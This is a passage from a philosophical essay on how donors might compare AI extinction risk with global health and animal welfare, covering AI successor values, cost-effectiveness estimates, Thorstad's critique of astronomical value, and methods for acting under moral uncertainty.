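Anyone who knows that some humans share their values should therefore prefer to keep humans in charge, by a factor of a thousand in this example. The advantage depends on those values being rare among the possible sets of values. If one in a hundred of the possible sets were utilitarian, AIs selecting at random would give utilitarianism about 1/100 of the weight on average, and humans might do no better. Barnett thinks wanting to create good experiences is a fairly simple idea that many kinds of conscious beings could arrive at. He also asked why Rohin was not equally worried about future generations of humans, whose values will also differ from ours. Rohin answered that he shares much more background with them.

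Barnett's argument refutes the assumption that, on the total view, every AI takeover would be as bad as an empty universe. His conclusion that alignment might be roughly neutral on that view is less secure, because being unsure which future is better is not the same as thinking they are equally good. Ryan also pointed out that humans who stay in control can create AIs with good values later. If AIs take over and turn out to feel nothing, nobody can reverse the takeover.

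### Whose wishes count, and who counts as human

Barnett thinks a long delay to AI is clearly worthwhile only for people who care about preserving the human species for its own sake. He considers that view speciesist, and objects that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. For people who care mainly about those now alive, he, for reasons similar to Bostrom's, expects delay to do more harm than good unless the risk is above about one in three.

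He is right that the usual case for delay needs more than the total view, but attachment to a species is not the only possible addition. People now alive have rights against companies that endanger them, and many want their children, languages and traditions to continue. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences must count those wishes too. The fact that people save little for distant descendants is little evidence that these wishes are weak, because no family's savings could affect whether humanity survives. On the total view, the wishes of eight billion people would still count for little beside an enormous future population of AIs, but they count for much more if only people now alive matter.

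The word "humanity" hides some disagreement about successors because, as Finneron-Burns notes, philosophers use it in many different ways. Bostrom once defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. By that definition, a superintelligent system that killed every member of our species would not cause human extinction, because the system would be part of humanity. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Two donors who both want to prevent human extinction might therefore disagree completely about a project to build our successors.

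Andrea Lavazza and Vilaça have defended creating artificial successors only for the case where human extinction is imminent and unavoidable. They think it would then be better to pass on some of what is valuable about humans than to do nothing. Torres called this "digital eugenics". Vilaça objects that neither author wants AIs to replace people who could have survived. The objection seems fair, because wanting successors if extinction is unavoidable does not imply wanting extinction.

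### AI as a cause without extinction as its target

A donor can care about AI risk without caring about human extinction, or the reverse, though people often treat them as one cause. The refuges that Shulman and Thornley discuss would do almost nothing except guard against extinction. An equivalence theorist has little reason to pay for them, and someone who shares Knutsson's view might oppose them. Both could support research that stops AI systems from attacking people, because it prevents suffering and, unless Epicurus is right that death does not harm the person who dies, the harm of early death.

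Even if extinction were impossible, other work on AI would matter, such as preventing the permanent servitude that one of Bostrom's readers feared. Bradley and Saad (2025) hold in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration. A negative utilitarian who is indifferent to humanity's survival could make preventing this mistreatment her cause, since companies may run enormous numbers of such systems. So could a total utilitarian who is persuaded by Barnett and wants any successors to humanity to be happy.

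That leaves few people with no reason to work on AI. Nihilists, whom Leech also exempted, have none. Someone who wants humanity extinct by any means also has none, if she is confident that AI would cause extinction and create no suffering of its own. If she thinks AI might instead keep people or other minds alive in misery, she has a reason to want that prevented.

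## Choosing a cause within one moral theory

A person can have some reason to work on AI risk and a better reason to buy malaria nets or campaign for hen welfare. If she is sure of her moral theory, she can compare the three causes by how much good each does per dollar, or per hour if she is choosing a career. Her theory specifies what counts as good and whose good counts, which gives her one unit for all three. Someone who counts only people now alive might use lives saved or years of life. A total utilitarian uses well-being, whoever has it, and a negative utilitarian uses suffering prevented. She then estimates how many units each cause yields, weighting uncertain results by their probability. This method doesn't work for a contractualist who compares claims one at a time, because she has no unit to add up.

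The choice of which beings to count can even determine whether preventing extinction is good or bad. *questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that most beings now alive are animals and that their lives are probably bad on average, so if animals count, the end of all life on earth would be good even on a person-affecting view. But humans plausibly help by reducing the number of wild animals, which is a reason to want humans to survive. The donor therefore has to decide whether animals count before she estimates anything.

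### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

It is hard to estimate directly how much good a dollar does for a problem like AI risk, so many donors split the estimate into three parts. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours later adopted the quantitative version.

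The table applies it to AI risk on the narrow person-affecting view, using invented figures. It assumes that the risk of extinction is 10%, so removing it would save 800 million lives in expectation. It also assumes that the world spends $1 billion a year on the problem, and that doubling that spending would remove a thousandth of the risk.

| Factor | Definition | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Good done for each 1% of the problem solved | 8 million lives |
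| Tractability | Share of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources | 0.001% |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources for each extra dollar | 1% for every $10 million |

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per dollar, which is the marginal effect:

8,000,000 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0008 lives per dollar, or $1,250 per life

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* suggests that each doubling of resources probably solves about the same share of a problem. In its example, the first doubling costs $1 billion and the second costs $2 billion, so each dollar in the second does half as much good. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on efforts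 against factory farming. In percentage terms, an extra dollar therefore adds at least 3,000 times as much to the efforts against factory farming as to global health.

Some problems don't follow this pattern. If a treaty on AI works only once enough countries have joined, the campaign that wins the last signature needed achieves more than the one that wins the first, so it helps that others are already working on the problem. For such cases, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a version of the method that replaces neglectedness with leverage, which measures how existing work changes the value of additional work.

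Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies less between problems than people think, whereas one problem can easily be 300 times as large as another. The paper makes an exception for problems that nobody has a feasible plan to solve, and many sceptics think AI risk is one of them.

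The method is also easy to abuse by taking the scale from a broad problem and the neglectedness from a narrow part of it. Nobody may be working on malaria in one village, so malaria there looks extremely neglected, but the scale of that problem is tiny. Someone who combines the village's neglectedness with the scale of malaria in the whole of Africa will get an absurdly good result. A donor makes the same mistake by comparing the whole danger from AI with the budgets of a few small alignment charities.

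When comparing careers, 80,000 Hours also considers personal fit. It says the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so a gifted epidemiologist might do more good in malaria research even if AI risk is the better cause for a typical worker. Fit matters much less for donors, who give money rather than work.

### If only people now alive count

The calculation above is equivalent to $1 billion lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the same money lowers the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each.

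GiveWell (2021), which looks for the most cost-effective charities, gives figures for the alternative in a guide it updated in November 2025. Across its four top charities, the average cost of saving a life was between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets. At $4,500, $1 billion would save about 222,000 lives. The AI project matches that if it lowers the risk by

222,000 ÷ 8 billion = 0.0028 percentage points, or about 1 in 36,000

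The break-even point is 0.0036 percentage points at $3,500 per life and 0.0023 at $5,500. To break even, $1 billion has to remove about one part in 3,600 of the risk if the risk is 10%, but one part in 36 if it is 0.1%, which is much harder to believe.

Several adjustments move the break-even point by a factor of about two. Malaria mostly kills children under five, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*. If saving a child adds 60 years of life and the average person would lose 40 in an AI catastrophe, the AI project has to save one and a half times as many lives to break even. Assuming the very long lifespans Bostrom discusses would remove this adjustment, but it wouldn't give AI work much of an advantage, because a child saved from malaria could also live for centuries if AI went well.

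Other adjustments favour AI work. GiveWell's figures are averages, and the next donation may save fewer lives. In an example from its guide, $1 million spent on nets where malaria is worst saves 200 lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives at $8,000 each. For a donor who gives after the first $1 million, the relevant cost is $8,000. In 2025, GiveWell considered programmes at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark and estimated that its grants averaged 16 times. If extra money went to programmes near that minimum, saving a life might cost about $9,000, and the break-even point would halve.

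These programmes would also find it difficult to absorb an extra $1 billion. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects the programmes to save about 86,000 lives. But AI safety would have the same difficulty, and donors there can also displace one another. If a large grantmaker would have funded a laboratory anyway, a donation to that laboratory pays for whatever the grantmaker supports instead.

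The biggest uncertainty by far is how much $1 billion lowers the risk. Suppose a donor finds the 0.01-point estimate plausible but thinks there is a 90% chance that the work achieves nothing. Her expected cost per life rises from $1,250 to $12,500, and she should fund the malaria charity. 80,000 Hours treats two problems as a close call if their scores differ by 3 points or fewer, a factor of about 30. By that standard, $1,250 and $125,000 are both close to GiveWell's $4,500. Someone who counts only people now alive can reasonably choose either cause, but has little basis for confidence that AI risk is the better one.

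### Lewis's estimate from 2018

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made what he believed was the first estimate of this kind. If everyone had died the next day, the 7.6 billion people then alive would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and borrowed from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity the assumption that spending $1 billion every year would lower that risk to 0.99%. On these assumptions, a single year's spending would save around 330,000 years of life in expectation.

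Lewis put the cost at between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. But dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years of life gives only about $3,000 per year. His mean is probably higher because he averaged the cost per year across many possible values of the inputs, and that cost is enormous when the money achieves almost nothing. Someone who wants to save as many expected years as possible should use the $3,000 figure.

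On either figure, reducing existential risk is much more cost-effective than extra health spending in rich countries and much less cost-effective than the best global health charities. A charity that gives a child 60 more years of life for $4,500 pays $75 per year. Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk was a good buy on a person-affecting view but probably not the best one, and added that "we should be suspicious if it were". He also thought people who saw a higher risk or easier ways to reduce it might reasonably rank it first.

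Many forecasts made since 2018 are higher. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, all of it within the next 20 years. The yearly risk is then 50 times what Lewis assumed. If $1 billion still removes 1% of a year's risk, the cost falls to about $60 per year of life, slightly less than the malaria charity's. But the 1% was not an estimate for AI, and shorter timelines may leave less time for the money to have any effect.

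When the danger comes also matters more on this view than on most others. Lewis points out that if only people alive today count, preventing extinction ten years from now is worth less than preventing it now, because some of those people will have died and their replacements don't count. A broader person-affecting view counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, so a bomb set today to go off in a thousand years still harms its victims. On that view, preventing extinction later keeps most of its value, though the population will be older and so have fewer years to lose.

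### A bargain for a government can be a poor buy for a donor

At $125,000 per life saved, the AI project would easily pass the tests that governments use, since American officials value a statistical life at around $7 million or more. But the malaria charity could save about 28 lives with the same $125,000.

The government wants to know whether its citizens get more from a measure than they pay for it, and in principle it can fund everything that passes. The donor has a fixed amount to give and wants to know where it does the most good. She can also consider buying nets for Nigerian children instead, which a government agency deciding on rules for American laboratories doesn't normally do. A project costing $5 million per life could pass the government's test, even though the same sum would save about 1,100 lives through the charity. She may still have good reason to lobby the government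 to fund the project if a small campaign can influence how a large public budget is spent.

### If future lives count equally

The total view also counts everyone who could live later if extinction is prevented. If humanity lasts another million years, with ten billion people alive at any time and lifespans of 80 years, 125 trillion people will live. Lowering the risk by 0.0001 percentage points then saves 125 million lives in expectation. If this costs $1 billion, the cost per life is $8, compared with $125,000 on the narrow view. The project is less cost-effective than malaria nets on the narrow view, but more than 500 times as cost-effective on the total view.

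The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended this expected-value argument for strong longtermism. They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every near-best option overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Someone can accept that future people matter equally and still reject this claim, because it also requires that we can affect the far future and that humanity is likely to have one.

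### Why a high risk shortens the future

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad challenges the last of these requirements without disputing the total view or the use of expected value. His target is the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He begins with the constant-risk model from the art lover's example, which he credits to Ord. Here *v* is the value of each century that humanity survives, *r* is the risk of extinction in every century, and *f* is the fraction of this century's risk that a project removes. The expected value of the future is

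*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand.

The project raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and later ones, so the project is worth *f* × *v*. The risk cancels out, as it did for the art lover, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. But reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. It is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20%, because humanity is then likely to die out soon afterwards anyway.

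The table shows what this does to the cost per life, assuming a 10% risk this century and 12.5 billion lives per century.

| What $1 billion takes off the risk | Only people now alive count | Total view, with a 10% risk in every century | Total view, with a million safe years after this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $1,250 | $80 | $0.08 |
| 0.0001 points | $125,000 | $8,000 | $8 |

Thorstad's model makes the cost on the total view a thousand times higher. The AI project still beats the malaria charity in the first row but loses in the second. His argument therefore defeats the claim that almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else, but some AI projects could still be excellent. He allows that such work could be quite valuable, and that some of it might be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

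Later centuries may, however, be better or more populous than this one. If their value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the project is worth *f* × *v*/*r*, where *f* is the fraction of this century's risk it removes, *v* is the value of this century and *r* is the risk per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half as much as this century if the risk is 20%, and 50 times as much if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5 times as much as this century at the higher risk and 49,950 times as much at the lower. Growth therefore raises the project's value far more for people who think the risk is low than for those who think it is high.

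A project might also lower the risk in every later century, for instance by creating a lasting institution. But if the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth only five ninths of a century.

### A dangerous period followed by safety

Many people who think the risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" in which a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself before it learns to control its powers. If humanity gets through such a period, a long future may follow, so helping it through could be worth a great deal.

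Suppose the danger lasts for *N* centuries, including this one, with risk *r* in each, and then drops to a lower level, *q*, for good. The project is then worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it can never exceed *f* × *v*. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. Thorstad works out what removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes. The results are in centuries like the present one:

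| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, she should do a lot to survive it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does and should try to enjoy the time she has.

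The time-of-perils reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. That is a lot to assume, because people usually attribute today's high risk to how powerful technology has become, and future technology will be more powerful still. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety anyway.

One is that humanity will grow wiser. He thinks this idea lacks detail. Greater international unity, for example, would make governments consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's population, so reducing the risk would become less than seven times as important to them.

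The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another reason. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to people and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas the main worries, AI and engineered pathogens, come from technology. The model also depends on societies spending the best amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

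The remaining reason is that humanity will settle other planets. Settling them would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, and from all causes at 1 in 6. A superintelligent system that had taken over the earth could probably also overpower a few colonists on Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument most relevant to AI, that AI itself could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control every other risk. If that is possible, this century could matter enormously. But many people would consider permanent rule by one authority a catastrophe in itself, and the donor would need to think that the authority would govern well.

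She can act on this without being convinced of it. If she gives the best case in the table a 1% chance, that alone makes the project worth 1.6 centuries, 16 times its value under constant risk. Doubts about the time of perils therefore weaken the longtermist case much less for someone who maximises expected value than for someone who ignores unlikely possibilities.

### The same values with a different attitude to risk

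80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as solving a tenth of it for certain, but acknowledges that a risk-averse person might not value them equally. This matters a great deal for AI, because a donor will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

Suppose three donors count only people now alive and value every life equally. Each can spend $1 billion either on the malaria charity or on giving humanity an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving a 10% risk of extinction. The charity would save 222,000 children from malaria, but AI might soon kill them, so the expected number saved is 200,000.

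One donor maximises expected lives saved. The other two are cautious and square the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the number of lives saved, which makes unlikely benefits count for much less. One of them applies this rule to the difference she herself makes, and the other applies it to how the world turns out, whoever is responsible.

| What the donor considers | Score of the AI project | Score of the malaria charity |
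|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| The difference she makes, cautiously | 80 | 180,000 |
| How the world turns out, cautiously | 1.44 million | 180,000 |

The donor who wants to be fairly sure of making a difference strongly prefers the malaria charity. The donor who is cautious about the fate of the world prefers the AI project by a factor of eight, because for her extinction is the worst outcome and the project makes it less likely. That is twice the factor for the donor who maximises expected lives. If the cautious donor also counted future people and feared a future full of misery, extinction might no longer be the worst outcome, and her caution could count against preventing it.

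Other people ignore very small probabilities to avoid fanaticism, the philosophers' term for letting a tiny chance of an enormous gain decide everything. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 would reject the project that costs $8 per life on the total view, because it has only a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of making the difference. She could still fund the project with a 1-in-10,000 chance.

The implications of such a rule are less clear for an ordinary donor. If she gives $5,500 to buy malaria nets, she has about a 63% chance of saving at least one child, assuming the children's deaths are independent. If she gives it to the stronger AI project, her share of the effect is a chance of about 1 in 2 billion, far below her threshold. But about 180,000 donors like her could pay for the whole project, and their combined chance would be above the threshold. If each considers only her own donation,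 none will give, even though they would all support the project if they decided as a group.

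## Choosing a cause across moral theories

A donor who is unsure which moral theory is right has no single unit for comparing AI risk with malaria nets and hen welfare. She may lean towards counting only people alive now, suspect that future people matter just as much, and be unable to rule out that hens matter too. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do but is unsure whether she is obliged to donate it.

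Choosing a cause is harder for a donor who is unsure which moral theory is right than for one who accepts a single theory. The theories measure good in different units, and some don't measure it at all. A Kantian may call an act forbidden, for example, but wouldn't call it ten times as wrong as lying. Philosophers also disagree about how to combine theories, so a donor who has assigned a probability to each one may still not know which cause to choose.

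Some philosophers think that what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, whatever she believes about it, so she has no need to combine theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism. Brian Weatherson argues that people who act on their beliefs about morality care too much about doing right as such and too little about those who need help. But the donor can't find out which theory is true before she gives, so externalism gives her no usable advice.

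### One donor and three theories

Suppose she divides her credence, or degree of belief, among three theories. The table gives each cause a score for choiceworthiness, which is how strongly a theory favours an option. She worked out each row separately, using methods that apply within a single theory. All the figures are invented.

| Theory | Credence | AI risk | Health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
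| Total view | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Present-people view | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Animal-focused view | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The simplest method is to follow the theory she finds most likely. That is the present-people view, so she gives everything to health. But this method leaves out how much is at stake on the other theories. Suppose someone is 51% sure that a species of animal has no moral standing, and they can gain a trivial benefit for a human by doing those animals enormous harm. By this method they should go ahead, although they think there is a 49% chance that this would be an atrocity.

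The result also depends on how she counts theories. The present-people view comes in at least two versions, one that counts lives saved and one that counts years of life. If she gives each version a probability of 0.25, the animal-focused view becomes her favourite theory, at 0.3, and all her money goes to helping hens, even though she still thinks it as likely as not that health is the best cause.

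She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be best, which is health however she divides the view. But that method also ignores the stakes. In other cases it can rank one option above another, that one above a third, and the third above the first.

### Adding up the strength of reasons

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, at least where theories are comparable. The donor multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds up the results. For AI risk, this gives

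0.2 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 202

Animals get 3.2 and health gets 2.7, so she should give everything to AI risk.

This reasoning treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) gives the example of a cyclist who locks her bike even if the chance of theft that day is under 5%, because locking it is a small inconvenience compared with losing it. Similarly, the donor takes the total view seriously because so much is at stake if it is true.

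But the sum is meaningful only if a point on one theory is worth as much as a point on another. Suppose she multiplies the animal-focused view's scores by 1,000. The causes keep the same order and proportions on that view, so its implications are unchanged. But the expected score for animals is now about 3,000, so she gives all the money to help hens.

She therefore needs an exchange rate between theories, and one way to find it is to look for something that has the same value on each. Presumably, saving a child now alive has the same value on the total view and the present-people view, and the two differ only on whether future people count as well. She can then multiply the total view's row by five to make the two scores for health equal, which increases AI risk's lead.

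This doesn't work for every pair of theories. Suppose a utilitarian values a life by its length in years, while a prioritarian values it by the square root of its length, so that extra years count for more in a short life. If a girl of 16 lives to 25, the extra nine years are worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. If a woman of 64 lives to 73, the extra nine years are still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. The exchange rate is 9 to 1 in the first case and roughly 17 to 1 in the second, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either.

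Other philosophers think that all moral theories share one universal scale, so two versions of a theory can rank every option the same way and still differ in how much everything matters. This makes comparisons possible in principle, but it is hard to see how the donor could find evidence for one version over the other.

### Giving each theory an equal say

If theories can't be compared, the donor can rescale them so that none has more influence than her credence in it justifies. Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst as equally bad. If each theory's best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0, AI risk scores 0.6, health 0.5 and animals 0.3. Critics replied that there was no particular reason to equalise the theories' best and worst scores instead of, say, their best and average scores.

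MacAskill and colleagues argue that the better way to give theories equal influence is to equalise their variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores are spread. To do this, the donor subtracts each theory's average score from its three scores and divides the results by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. On the present-people view, for example, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2.16, so AI risk's score of 4 becomes (4 − 3) ÷ 2.16, or 0.46.

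| Theory | AI risk | Health | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Present-people view | 0.46 | 0.93 | −1.39 |
| Animal-focused view | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Total, weighted by credence | 0.30 | 0.11 | −0.41 |

The total view's score for AI risk has shrunk from 1,000 to 1.41, the same as the animal-focused view's score for hens. AI risk still has the highest overall score because it is a close second on the present-people view, the theory she finds most likely. That view contributes 0.23 to AI risk's overall score, nearly as much as the 0.28 from the total view.

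If AI risk scored 1 instead of 4 on the present-people view, the totals would be −0.16 for AI risk, 0.34 for health and −0.18 for animals, so health would rank first. Health moves into first place once the score falls below about 3.2. Whether the score should be 4 or 1 depends largely on how much the work lowers the risk, a factual question on which plausible estimates differ by far more than a factor of four.

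A cause that ranks high on several theories can therefore win even if it ranks first on hardly any of them. AI risk is the best cause only on a theory in which the donor has a credence of 0.2. Someone who wants to persuade her to support work on AI risk might do better to show that it saves present lives cheaply than to argue for the total view.

Equalising the variance over just these three causes, however, lets a trivial difference influence her choice as much as a huge one. Suppose the animal-focused view gave them 9.8, 9.8 and 10, because all three did almost equally well for animals. The rescaled scores would be exactly the same as before. She could avoid this by equalising the variance over all possible options instead. A theory would then have more influence on this choice if the choice mattered unusually much according to that theory. But there are infinitely many possible options,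 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no obviously right way to weight them.

### Theories that only rank or forbid

Some theories rank the causes without specifying how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method, the Borda rule. On each theory, a cause gains one point for every cause ranked below it and loses one for every cause ranked above it, and the donor weights the points by her credence in the theory. In her case, health gets 0.5, AI risk 0.1 and animals −0.6. Health wins because the rule ignores how close AI risk came to it on the present-people view. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reject the rule for theories that do specify how much better one cause is than another.

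A theory made up only of prohibitions would treat giving to any of the three causes as equally acceptable, because none of these choices breaks an ordinary moral rule. The theory would therefore have no effect on which cause has the highest expected choiceworthiness. A donor using that measure could be 99.9% sure of the theory and still have to choose according to the theories that share the remaining 0.1%.

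Prohibitions matter more for someone offered a safety job at a company that may be endangering everyone. If she thinks taking part in that would be infinitely wrong, even a tiny chance of doing so outweighs any number of lives she might save in the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a less extreme version, in which saving lives adds at most 100 points in total, however many she saves, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. She must then never knowingly kill someone to save others, but she may accept up to a 10% risk of killing someone if she can save enough people. This would let her weigh a small chance of complicity against the good she expects to do in the job.

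### Dividing the money and making deals

The donor could also split her money among the theories in proportion to her credence in each, so that 20% goes to AI risk, 50% to health and 30% to animals. This needs no exchange rate. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, think many people find such a split natural. They give the example of Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens.

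Splitting resources proportionally between moral theories can be disastrous when the parts interfere with each other. In one example, a flooding mine has ten giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can save all the animals in one shaft by blocking it with bricks, but partly blocking both shafts kills every animal. If she blocks neither, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive. She is equally torn between a theory that favours saving the canaries and one that favours saving the giraffes. If she divides the bricks between the shafts, she gets the outcome both theories rank last. Tossing a coin to choose which shaft to block would save five giraffes and ten canaries on average, so leaving both open is better on either theory.

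Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a bargain between imagined representatives, one for each moral theory. Each representative owns a share of the money proportional to the donor's credence in her theory and can make deals with the others. If they find no deal that benefits them all, each spends her own share as she likes.

Suppose Jane is equally torn between the total view and antinatalism. The total view's representative would fund fertility treatment and antinatalism's would fund contraception, so their efforts would cancel out. Both think malaria nets do some good. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues score each split as 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* for the total view and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* for antinatalism. If the representatives can't agree, both score zero.

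To choose among possible deals, they use a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the highest product of the two gains. Here the product is

(3*m* + 10(*f* − *c*)) × (3*m* − 10(*f* − *c*)) = 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)²

This is highest when all the money goes to malaria. Each side then gains 3, though malaria was neither side's first choice.

The same could happen with AI. A donor torn between speeding up AI to save people now alive and delaying it to protect future generations might fund two campaigns that cancel each other out. Both representatives could instead agree to fund alignment research that doesn't delay AI.

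Our original donor's representatives have nothing to trade, because an extra dollar for AI risk has to come from health or animals, which would leave at least one representative worse off. Her money therefore stays divided 20, 50 and 30.

| Method | Scores in the original table | Present-people view gives AI risk 1 instead of 4 | Animal-focused scores multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Health | Health | Health |
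| Expected choiceworthiness | AI risk | AI risk | Animals |
| Equal variance | AI risk | Health | AI risk |
| Borda rule | Health | Health | Health |
| Bargaining | 20/50/30 split | 20/50/30 split | 20/50/30 split |

Bargaining is unaffected by a theory's scale, because multiplying all of one side's scores by the same number doesn't change which deal has the highest product. Bargaining can also leave a donor more freedom. She might think morality most likely permits her to buy a new car, but give some credence to a theory that requires her to donate the money. Since both theories permit donating and only one permits the car, expected choiceworthiness tends to favour donating everything, however small that credence is. Under bargaining, she has to donate only the share that corresponds to that credence. A small credence in a demanding theory is therefore a weak reason to claim that she must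 put everything into AI risk.

### Careers, parliaments and package deals

A career is harder to divide than a donation. For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that each representative holds a lottery ticket, and that her chance of winning the right to decide equals the credence in her theory. The representatives can make deals before the draw. If they make none, our donor has a 20% chance of going into AI safety, 50% into health and 30% into animal welfare.

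Many people would object to choosing a career by lottery, and more strongly to deciding matters of life and death that way. If someone gives 10% credence to a theory on which she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, following the lottery could mean killing him. One of the three philosophers finds this use of chance plausible, while another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose the option that would have been most likely to win the lottery. On this approach, she wouldn't push the man, and the donor would go into health.

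In an older proposal, the moral parliament, delegates for each theory vote on what she should do. Her parliament would have 20 delegates for the total view, 50 for the present-people view and 30 for the animal-focused view. Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could win every vote without compromising. Toby Newberry and Ord suggest giving each option a chance of being chosen equal to its share of the votes, so that small groups have something to bargain with.

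Such bargains depend on which decisions the delegates consider together. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Total utilitarianism slightly favours the killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If Jenny considers both decisions together, the delegates can trade, so she kills nobody and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. If she considers them separately, the delegates have nothing to trade, and each decision is evenly split.

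Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because how finely Jenny divides up her decisions seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider together whatever she is able to decide now. This rule gives a sensible answer in Jenny's case, but it is vague for a donor who could plan one gift, a year's giving or a whole career. If the donor plans further ahead, AI risk might gain from such trades, because the total view places so much more importance on it than on most other decisions.

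### When one theory swamps the others

The total view determined which cause had the highest expected choiceworthiness, although the donor gave it a credence of only 0.2. If she lowered that credence and kept the other two in the same proportion, AI risk would still rank first until her credence in the total view fell to about 1 in 800. Greaves and Ord show that this pattern holds beyond these invented scores. On the total view, the value of preventing extinction keeps increasing as the possible future population grows. The value of ignoring the risk stays limited on the average view, which counts only average well-being, and on views that count only present people. If the future population is large enough, the total view therefore outweighs these rivals, however unlikely the donor thinks it is.

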